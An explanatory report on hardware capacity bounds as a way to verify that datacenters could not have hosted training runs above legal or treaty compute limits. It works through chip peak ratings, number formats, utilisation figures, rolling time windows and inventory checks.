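# Using datacenter hardware capacity to rule out frontier-scale AI training runs

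## What the capacity argument claims and which limits it serves

Training an AI model takes a countable number of arithmetic operations, and a datacenter with a known set of chips can perform only so many in a given time. A hardware capacity check uses that maximum to enforce a limit on the operations used in training. If every chip in a facility, running at full speed for the whole period, could not have performed as many operations as the limit allows, then nobody trained a model above the limit there, whatever software the chips were running. Researchers have proposed such checks for domestic regulation and for treaties between states that do not trust each other's declarations.

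A modern model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run sets these numbers, usually by feeding the model data and adjusting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the model's errors. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, measured in FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, counts "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

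Developers train models on AI accelerators ("chips" from here on), processors built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as the Nvidia H100 or Google's TPUs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes them from consumer graphics cards such as the Nvidia RTX 4090, which have slower links to one another. The largest training runs occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each chip has a peak throughput, the highest FLOP/s it can reach in a given number format. The H100's is 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures other chips against this figure, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

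### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The inventory lists every AI chip that was in the facility during the window, meaning the period over which compute counts towards the limit.
2. No chip can exceed its peak throughput, so the facility cannot exceed its capacity bound, the number of operations that all the chips would perform at peak without a pause.
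3. The capacity bound lies below the compute limit.
4. Therefore no training run above the limit took place wholly in this facility and within this window.

A hundred H100s running for ninety days at their 16-bit peak could perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's rules for the largest models begin. Switching to an 8-bit format roughly doubles the H100's speed, but the total still falls far short. This limit holds regardless of what code the operator ran or whether the operator is honest about it.

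The conclusion follows from the premises, so it can be wrong only if a premise is wrong, and some errors in the premises matter more than others. Real training never holds a chip at its peak for months, so the bound overstates how much computation the facility did. This error is harmless because if the overstated figure is below the limit, the true one is too. Leaving a chip out of the inventory lowers the bound and can make the conclusion false. A bound above the limit shows that a forbidden run was possible, but it is not evidence that one happened.

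The capacity argument covers only runs carried out "wholly in this facility and within this window". A run that began earlier, or that shared its work with another site, could pass the limit while this facility stayed under its own bound. Legal definitions of training add to this problem because they count operations that may have happened elsewhere. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which carries the AI Act's explanatory text on the threshold, includes pre-training (the long first phase in which a model learns general patterns), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) would also count the training of a larger model towards the total for a smaller model that learns from its output. Under definitions like these, a modest facility could finish training a model whose cumulative compute is far above the limit. The capacity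 bound would still be correct for the operations performed on site, but it would provide little information about the resulting model.

### Incapable, or capable and doing something else

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to show that some chips did not take part in a large training run. One is to show that the chips are incapable of it, and the other is to show that they are capable but were used for something else. Scher and Thiergart would apply the incapacity test first, using the number and type of chips to exclude as much hardware as possible from further monitoring. This is partly to save effort, since someone with a single personal computer should not have to account for its use, and inspectors' time is better spent elsewhere.

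Whatever remains after that needs what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the operator shows that verified permitted work used so many chip-hours that too few were left for a violation. This is much harder to prove. Training and other AI workloads consist of the same basic arithmetic, so they are hard to tell apart by observing the chips from outside. The more reliable methods involve access to code, and in the futures Scher and Thiergart consider, the code and weights of leading models could be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

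An inspector can check a claim of incapacity by counting chips, identifying their types and installing cameras, without seeing any code. This is the capacity argument's main attraction for states that want assurance but also want to keep secrets, and it is why the argument is worth developing as fully as possible before turning to the alternatives.

The line between incapacity and abstention is not sharp. A chip with its power cut is incapable only while the power stays off. Scher and Thiergart also discuss small groups of chips whose outside connections are too slow for them to contribute efficiently to a larger run. An operator who relies on such a restriction claims that the chips could not have taken part, and need not prove what they did instead. In both cases, though, somebody has to keep checking that the restriction is still in place, whereas a small number of chips stays small until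 someone brings in more.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that it may be difficult to exempt datacenters on the basis of low capacity, even those with only hundreds or low thousands of chips. Training methods that spread a run over several sites could let clusters of, say, 5,000 chips act together, and a state that wanted to break an agreement would have a strong incentive to use these methods.

### How the idea developed

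Shavit's March 2023 paper is an early and detailed proposal for using hardware to check compliance with rules on AI training. A Prover must show that it is following the rules, and a Verifier checks. The paper assumes that the Prover will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. The proposal is modeled on nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check whether centrifuges that could enrich uranium for either a reactor or a bomb are being used for one or the other.

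Shavit's own system mostly rules out a forbidden run by showing what the chips were doing instead. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, the Prover would keep a record of each training run, and the Verifier would check that the snapshots match the records. Capacity matters for the hardware that the system does not monitor. When Shavit wrote, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the system relies on and some that governments might never locate. The capacity of these chips, together with that of consumer hardware, limits how small a run the system can reliably detect.

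Scher and Thiergart then made exclusion a separate step, before any inspection of workloads. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) fitted both parts into a wider scheme adapted from one the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. They split verification into checks on declared uses of compute and checks that no undeclared uses exist. The second set of checks requires accounting for the use of every known datacenter and establishing that no hidden datacenters or large scattered collections of chips are available for a violation. The capacity argument can help with known datacenters, since a small enough facility needs no further accounting, but it cannot help with hidden ones because it takes an inventory as its first premise.

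Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the same reasoning to decide what to monitor. Their rule is that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control, and they apply it to combinations of chips as well as to single sites. They expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first of the resulting tasks to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility looks much like any other building.

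### The limits that the argument would serve

A capacity bound is useful only against a number. Governments have written a few such numbers into law, and researchers have proposed many more.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu says the Commission is to amend the threshold as technology changes. In California, the governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). The state's later law, SB 53, uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

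Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, covered both training runs and hardware. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that was housed in a single datacenter, connected by a network of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. These thresholds were to apply until the Secretary defined others. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

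| Instrument | Limit on training compute | What follows above it | Test of hardware capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Presumption of systemic risk | None | Law; the Commission can amend the figure |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency duties for the developer | None | Law, enacted 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological sequence data) | Reports to the federal government | 10^20 operations per second in one datacenter, linked at over 100 Gbit/s | Rescinded January 2025 |
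| Treaty draft of Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models; 10^22 for monitoring | Prohibition above 10^24 and 10^23; approval and monitoring above 10^22 | Registration above 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |

The order's cluster criterion was purely a capacity test, based on what the machines could do regardless of how they were being used. It was a loose way to rule out large runs. A cluster at the reporting line, about 100,000 H100s by their 16-bit peak, could in theory perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days. A cluster a tenth that size fell outside the criterion but could still perform as many operations in about four months. A cluster's absence from the government's list therefore did not show that it was unable to host a reportable run, and the government depended on developers to report models trained on mid-sized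 clusters.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues ties hardware to the limit much more tightly. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored facility and on a register that each government updates at least every 90 days. They chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many (they put the cost at about $500,000 in 2025) and because smaller clusters would be harder still to find. The choice also rests on a calculation that 16 H100s, working in an 8-bit format at half their peak rate, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

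The draft calls the two-year run "somewhat impractical", which is suitably cautious because the same chips would need only one year at full peak. A strict capacity bound can therefore rule out such a run on a sixteen-chip cluster only over a period shorter than a year. The bound is less useful for the limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, which sixteen H100s at half speed reach in about 73 days. An unregistered cluster could break that limit, so the draft relies on forbidding it to do so.

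Sixteen H100s running at their 8-bit peak perform about 10^24 operations in a year, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of chips. For a one-year window, inspectors can therefore use the capacity argument to clear facilities of up to roughly 160 H100s against a limit of 10^25 operations, 1,600 against 10^26 and 16,000 against 10^27. A tenfold lower limit may be safer on other grounds, but it also cuts the maximum size they can clear this way to a tenth, so they have to check the facilities between the new and old maximums by other means.

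Proposed limits range from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists suggestions of 10^21 (Miotti and Wasil), 10^23 (Bilge), 10^24 (Trager and colleagues) and 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight more recent proposals and found that four name a limit, from 10^24 in Scher and colleagues' proposal to 10^27 in Aguirre's and in one by Miotti and colleagues. The proposal by Miotti and colleagues also caps processing speed at 10^19 FLOP/s. Hardware at that cap would take about three years at peak to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the two limits reinforce each other, unlike those in the executive order.

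Interest in limits that states could verify has spread beyond specialists. Scher and colleagues cite a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. But they concede that the political will for an agreement like theirs does not yet exist.

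### What counts as frontier-scale

"Frontier-scale" has no fixed value, because the largest runs keep growing. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months, and add that by early 2025 frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days. This figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate for any particular model, but it puts the frontier of early 2025 at around 10^26 FLOP.

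The better published estimates of training compute tend to be for models smaller than the largest. Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and describe models of this size as near the frontier in 2025. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year, but caution that public data allows confident estimates for only some models. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that frontier training compute was growing four to five times a year. Extrapolating at that rate puts the largest runs of 2026 well past 10^26 FLOP and probably past 10^27, though the rate may have changed.

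The limits in the table therefore differ in how they compare with the compute used to train actual models. The treaty draft's 10^24 is below the training compute of models that were good but not among the best in 2025. Scher and colleagues set it that low to leave room for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. The EU's 10^25 is above the training compute of the three models just named and well below that of the largest runs. SB 53's 10^26 was close to the frontier when California adopted it.

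The capacity argument cannot rule out a run above any of these limits at the datacenters where a frontier run would naturally take place, because those datacenters are too big. A site with 100,000 H100s exceeds even the 10^27 cut-off by a factor of about six. The argument can work only for smaller facilities, of which there are many. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on estimates by Pilz and Heim, estimate that 335 to 1,325 datacenters worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, enough for about 100.

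## Calculating the most compute a facility could deliver

The capacity bound is a multiplication followed by a sum. For each type of chip in a facility, the verifier multiplies the number of chips by the peak throughput of one chip and by the number of seconds those chips were present during the window:

capacity bound = sum over chip types of (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds present)

Chips that arrive or leave partway through the period go on a separate line, with the number of seconds they were at the facility. The chip count is an input to the calculation and has to come from an inspection.

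The choice of peak speed can change whether a verifier is able to clear a facility. For example, a facility with 1,000 H100s running for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s could perform about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the verifier could clear the facility. At the 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, the same chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the verifier could not clear it.

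The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain nearly the same formula, for a different purpose. A company that trains a general-purpose model has to know whether its training compute has passed 10^25 FLOP, and an annex describes two ways to estimate it. The hardware-based method is C = N × L × H × U, where C is training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how long the developer used them in seconds, H is the peak performance of one chip, and U is the average utilisation, or the share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The other method uses the model's design, and for many language models it gives training compute of roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of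 tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

The Commission's hardware formula gives the capacity bound when N covers every chip in the building, L covers the whole window and U is 1. In one of the annex's worked examples, a developer used H100s for 370,000 chip-hours. The Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50 per cent utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The capacity bound for the same chip-hours, at the 8-bit peak and full utilisation, is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is four times as much, with a factor of two from the number format and another from utilisation.

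The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25. According to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers must also keep records of how they made the estimate. A verifier who knows the hardware could compare such a record with the capacity bound. An estimate above the bound would mean that the inventory is incomplete, the estimate is wrong, or some of the training happened elsewhere.

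### Number formats and peak ratings

A number format determines how many bits a chip uses for each number. Fewer bits give less precision, but the chip can do more operations per second. The common 16-bit formats for training are FP16 and BF16, and the common 8-bit format is FP8. Halving the number of bits has roughly doubled the theoretical speed.

NVIDIA's product page lists higher figures for the H100 than the ones used above. The SXM version, the most powerful one, is rated at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 3,958 trillion in FP8. These ratings are "with sparsity", which means they count multiplications by zero that the chip skips as if it had performed them. The chip can skip these when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero. NVIDIA (2024) states in a datasheet of rounded figures that the specifications are "1/2 lower without sparsity", and the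 Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service, gives the same rule for the final figures.

| H100 SXM format | Rating with sparsity (trillion FLOP/s) | Dense peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,000 chips for 90 days at dense peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 (a format for 32-bit data) | 989 | about 495 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| FP16 and BF16 (16-bit) | 1,979 | 989 | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| FP8 and INT8 (8-bit) | 3,958 | 1,979 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

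The dense peak is the right one for a limit on operations performed, because a skipped operation is not performed. The estimate of the training run's compute must also leave out skipped operations. The 6 × P × D rule counts every parameter, including those that are zero, so its estimate for a sparse model could exceed a correct dense bound. The table is also easy to misread, because 1,979 is both the sparse 16-bit rating and the dense 8-bit peak. Someone who takes it for the sparse 8-bit rating and halves it will get a bound that is too low, which could rule out a training run that the facility was able to perform.

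The peak also depends on the version of the H100. On a datasheet from NVIDIA (2023), the PCIe version has a 16-bit rating of 1,513 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity, about a quarter less than the SXM version. The same datasheet lists the H100 NVL at 3,958 trillion FLOP/s with 188 GB of memory, while the current product page lists it at 1,671 trillion with 94 GB. The older datasheet appears to describe a pair of cards, since its memory figure is twice as large. A verifier who multiplied a count of single cards by the older rating would overstate the facility's capacity. This error would not lead the verifier to rule out a training run wrongly, but it would be unfair to the operator.

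Premise 2 of the capacity argument treats the peak as a physical ceiling, but a published rating is only approximately one. The ratings in the table cover only the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, explain that the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units can run at the same time as the tensor cores. NVIDIA rates those units at 67 trillion FLOP/s on the H100 SXM. A strict verifier can add this figure to the tensor-core rating, which raises the bound for the example facility by about 5 × 10^23 FLOP and changes neither result.

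A chip's peak rating is the number of operations per clock cycle multiplied by a maximum clock frequency, and power and heat usually keep the real frequency lower. However, Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA warn that the tensor cores may have a different maximum frequency from the one given for the rest of the chip. A verifier who doesn't know which frequency a rating is based on should add a margin to the rating.

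### Which operations the limits count

Whether to use the 16-bit or 8-bit peak depends partly on the law. In the EU, the European Commission says developers must count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, so a verifier has to use the 8-bit peak for the H100. The example facility could in principle exceed the EU's threshold.

The Commission's method could cause some confusion because the annex defines H as "peak theoretical performance" without specifying a number format, while its H100 example uses the 16-bit peak. If a developer trained in 8-bit, measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak, and then multiplied that utilisation by the 16-bit peak, the estimate would be half the correct value.

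In the treaty draft, Scher and colleagues count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number in the format used, "whichever is higher". An operation below 16 bits therefore counts as one operation, and an operation above 16 bits counts as more than one. For an H100, the 8-bit peak still gives the highest total. Counting integer operations too, as President Biden's executive order did, wouldn't raise that total, because the H100 is no faster in its 8-bit integer format than in FP8.

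Laws may also exclude certain kinds of work. The Commission excludes model evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose output is used to train the new one. It includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The formula stays the same under these rules because the bound covers every operation the chips could have performed on site, whether or not the law counts it.

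### What 4-bit formats do to the bound

The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic units, so 8-bit is its fastest format. NVIDIA added 4-bit units in its next generation of chips, Blackwell. A 4-bit number in the usual format has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so it can represent at most 16 distinct values. Training software compensates for this limited range of values by giving each small block of numbers a shared scale factor.

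According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), 4-bit hardware delivers two to three times the arithmetic performance of 8-bit. The Blackwell B300 has a dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. If its 8-bit peak is twice that, as on the H100, its 4-bit peak is between 9,000 and 13,500 trillion FLOP/s. In 90 days, a thousand B300s, the same number of chips as in the example facility, could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at their 16-bit peak, but between 7 × 10^25 and 10^26 at their 4-bit peak. The higher figure reaches the 10^26 limit in California's SB 53.

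It is less certain that anyone can train a frontier model in 4-bit precision. The NVFP4 paper describes training billion-parameter models on trillions of tokens, with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on up to 160 billion tokens. By the 6 × P × D rule, that is about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, below even the treaty draft's monitoring threshold. In Hu's tests, the fastest 4-bit software processed 37,900 tokens a second per chip, against 18,800 for 16-bit software on the same hardware. A slightly slower 4-bit version finished with a training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) 2.1 per cent above the 16-bit result. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

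A capacity bound is supposed to hold whatever software the operator uses, so the verifier has to base it on the fastest format the chip supports, even before this is settled. In Hu's results, the slightly slower version already performed the equivalent of 86 per cent of the hardware's 16-bit peak. Software only one-sixth faster would exceed that peak and make a bound based on it false.

An agreement could lower this figure by restricting the hardware. Scher and colleagues would allow limits on chips' numerical precision and FLOP/s, among other measures. If inspectors could confirm that such a limit was in force throughout the window, the verifier could use it in the formula instead of the manufacturer's peak. Otherwise the verifier would have only the operator's word that the chips ran below that peak.

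### How much of the peak training actually uses

Real training runs perform far fewer operations than the bound allows. Engineers usually express this as model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of peak throughput that goes into the operations the model mathematically requires:

MFU = (tokens processed per second × FLOP required per token) / peak FLOP/s

Training requires about six FLOP per parameter for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes two of these to the forward pass, in which the model processes the token using one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much work. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count. So if a model with 10 billion active parameters processes 6,600 tokens a second on each H100, each chip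 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and the MFU is 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak.

Chips also perform operations that the model doesn't strictly require. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips recalculate them. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes this repeated work. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, and an MFU of 30 per cent corresponds to an HFU of 40 per cent. Padding also adds a little work, because chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this added 2 to 3 per cent on average for large, well-aligned matrices, and at most about 9 per cent.

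The EU's count resembles the numerator of MFU, since the Commission lets developers leave out recomputation that saves memory. The capacity bound limits the numerator of HFU, which includes that recomputation and so is never smaller. A facility that could not have performed 10^25 operations in total therefore could not have reached 10^25 under the EU's count.

Recent measurements of MFU are mostly well below half:

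- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for steady pretraining on B300s, measured against the 16-bit peak, and 18 per cent on average once the slow periods after restarts are included.
- Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20 per cent over two weeks of training on a collection of large internal clusters. They give 35 to 50 per cent as the range that operators consider healthy.
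- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40 per cent. Its explanation of why larger runs do worse is that chips spend more time exchanging data and waiting for one another.

These figures are not all comparable. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) divides throughput by the peak for the number format in use, but Hu's 86 per cent is 4-bit throughput divided by a 16-bit peak. Using a 4-bit peak four to six times higher would reduce Hu's figure to between 14 and 22 per cent.

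Operators can also get their own figures wrong. In the clusters that Pedersen and colleagues examined, one job on 288 chips reported an MFU of 54 per cent and appeared to be among the most efficient, but counters built into the chips indicated 26 per cent. The training software had calculated the required operations with a formula that didn't fit the model's design. At the time, only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU.

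### Assuming full or half utilisation

Because so many measurements are below 50 per cent, a verifier could put 50 per cent into the formula. For the example facility, this would halve the 8-bit bound to 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold. It would also let the verifier clear facilities with twice as many chips. Keeping the strict formula and clearing facilities up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have the same effect.

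The halved figure would wrongly clear the example facility only if the operator averaged more than 65 per cent of the 8-bit peak for 90 days. None of the measurements above is close to that. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes training software for consumer graphics cards, found that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit made training about 50 per cent faster for sufficiently large models, rather than twice as fast. If the same held on H100s, a run that reached 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak would reach 60 per cent of that peak after switching to 8-bit, which is 30 per cent of the 8-bit peak. The example facility would then perform about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, less than half the EU's threshold.

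Still, the assumption that nobody will exceed half of a chip's peak is a forecast about software and engineering skill, whereas the peak itself is a hardware limit. The published averages come from operators who weren't responding to a verifier's estimate. An operator who knows that the verifier assumes 50 per cent has a reason to exceed it, and Hu doubled training speed on the same chips. Researchers also don't know how high utilization can go in practice. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable MFU for a given workload and cluster among the open problems in verification.

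The two errors also affect different people. If the verifier assumes too high a utilisation, an operator whose facility could not in practice have broken the limit has to accept monitoring, and inspectors lose time on it. Assuming too low a utilisation can clear a facility that could have broken the limit, which harms everyone who relied on the clearance, and they may never find out.

This makes 100 per cent the right figure for exempting a facility from further checks under a treaty, because one large undetected run could defeat the treaty's purpose. A domestic regulator that can demand records and impose fines risks less by using a lower figure. Even under a treaty, 50 per cent is useful for deciding which uncleared facilities to inspect first.

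### Choosing the window

A verifier that adds up capacity separately for each quarter can miss a training run that spans two quarters. Suppose 1,000 H100s arrive at a facility 45 days before the end of one quarter and leave 45 days into the next. The 8-bit bound for each quarter is 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the chips are there for 90 consecutive days and could perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

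A rolling sum closes this gap. Each day, the verifier adds up the facility's capacity over the most recent window, such as the preceding 90 days, and compares the total with the limit. The facility is clear only if the total never reaches the limit. In the example, the total reaches 10^25 on the 59th day.

A rolling sum does not help if its window is too short. A facility with 500 H100s can deliver at most 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 8-bit precision in any 90-day period, so it would pass a 90-day test indefinitely, but it could reach 10^25 FLOP in 117 days. The window has to be at least as long as the longest run the verifier considers plausible, and the verifier can't work out that length from the hardware. The EU's count is cumulative, with no expiry date. If a verifier applied it literally, the total would keep growing and even a small facility would eventually exceed the limit.

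Very long training runs are probably unattractive. In a post on the treaty draft's limits, MIRI, the institute behind the draft, calls a 730-day run unprecedentedly long. It also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, so a developer who starts a slow run today may be overtaken by one who starts next year with better methods. These reasons are weaker under a treaty. A developer whose only alternative is no large run may accept a slow one, and the draft would also restrict research on training methods, so waiting would bring less improvement. A one-year window is defensible for a commercial regulation. Two years or more would be safer under a treaty, but a facility could then have at most half as many chips and still be ruled out.

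A training run may have started before the verifier's records begin. Developers regularly save a model's weights and resume training later, so a model could already have been trained with a large amount of compute by the first inspection. If the verifier can establish when the chips were installed, the rolling sum can start from that date, but it would still leave out training done at another site.

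If a facility could have delivered at most 8 × 10^24 FLOP by today, no training run on site has passed 10^25 FLOP yet, but a run in progress could do so soon. The verifier therefore also needs to know how much time is left before a run could pass that threshold.

### How long a facility needs to reach a limit

Turning the formula around gives that time:

time to limit = limit / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s)

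For H100s at their dense 8-bit peak, the results are as follows. At half the peak, every time in the table doubles.

| Number of H100s | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37 days | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years | 16 years | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years | 16 years |
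| 10,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 8 minutes | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

The first row is the largest cluster that the treaty draft would leave unmonitored. At this peak, sixteen H100s perform 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about one year. Scher and colleagues calculated two years because they assumed 50 per cent utilisation. They call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic", meaning optimistic about how well the training would go.

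MIRI argues that a two-year run might be detected, but concedes that clusters of sixteen H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, so the chance of detection may be small.

Newer chips shorten these times further. The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak 16-bit speed or, alternatively, its speed multiplied by the number of bits. Under either method, a chip with 4-bit units can perform about twice as many operations per H100-equivalent as an H100 does in 8-bit. A cluster of such chips at the draft's limit could reach 10^24 operations in about six months at peak speed. The draft also caps an unmonitored cluster's total memory, which would exclude some of these clusters.

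Writing the limit in chip-hours could avoid arguments about formats, because a verifier can add up chip-hours without deciding what counts as an operation. Shavit mentions rules based on the total chip-hours used to train a model as one option. For H100s, 10^25 FLOP at the 8-bit peak corresponds to 1.4 million chip-hours. If a facility installed a different chip, however, the rule would need a rate for converting between the two, which would again depend on their speeds.

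The times in the table also limit how old an inventory may be. The treaty draft calls for register updates every 90 days. A thousand H100s could arrive just after one update, perform more than 10^25 operations, and leave before the next. They would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 in less than six days. For facilities of this size, the verifier needs a continuous record of which chips are present.

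## Confirming the number and type of chips

The capacity bound is only as accurate as the chip inventory used to calculate it. If an operator declares 1,000 H100s but the building holds 2,000, a verifier relying on the declaration will calculate half the true capacity, even if the arithmetic is correct.

Many inspection proposals focus on declared chips that have gone missing. Scher and Thiergart, for example, would send inspectors to datacenters mainly to check that declared chips are still there, because a missing chip may be running somewhere without supervision. To establish a capacity bound, inspectors also need to look for undeclared chips in the building.

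### Checks on the inventory

No single check is enough. The table lists them in roughly the order in which a verifier would use them.

| Check | What it establishes | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What the owner claims to hold | A report from the owner | Usable now |
| Physical count | What was in the inspected rooms on the day | Entry to the building and its servers | Technically feasible now, politically difficult |
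| Serial-number registry | Which individual chips a facility holds, and who owns them | Chip identifiers, with spot checks on site | High feasibility, under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Supply-chain records | How many chips an owner could have acquired | Chip factories, packaging plants and sellers | Practical for new chips, incomplete for those already sold |
| Design checks | Whether the building has hidden rooms | Plans, and visits during construction | Established for nuclear sites, proposed for datacenters |
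| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone moved or opened equipment between visits | Recording devices inside the facility | Established for nuclear sites, adaptable to datacenters |
| Control of arrivals and removals | When each chip was present | Doors and loading bays, at all hours | Feasible now with cameras and guards |

Verification starts with a declaration, which gives inspectors something to test. Baker and colleagues propose that owners of large numbers of AI chips report them confidentially. They consider this less sensitive than reporting what the chips are doing, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The agreement also has to define which chips count. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria in US export controls, which depend on a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker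 markets it for datacenters. The bound excludes any chip outside the definition, even though that chip can still perform computations.

A declaration proves little by itself, but a single undeclared server would show that it is false. Shavit would treat an operator's refusal to cooperate with the checks as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

In the physical count, how inspectors choose what to check determines which discrepancies they can find. If they pick entries from the operator's list and ask to see each chip, they can discover missing chips. To discover unlisted chips, they have to pick places in the building, including storerooms, and compare what they find there with the list.

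Serial numbers let inspectors tell one chip from another. Manufacturers often burn a number into the chip, and an inspector can read it electronically or on the chip itself. In Shavit's procedure, a match confirms that the operator has presented the right chip and has not secretly resold it. Inspectors can also use the number to look up the chip's model in the manufacturer's records and find its peak speed. Operators who do not want inspectors in their datacenters could remove the storage drives from selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site. This would protect secrets, but inspectors could not detect undeclared chips left in the building.

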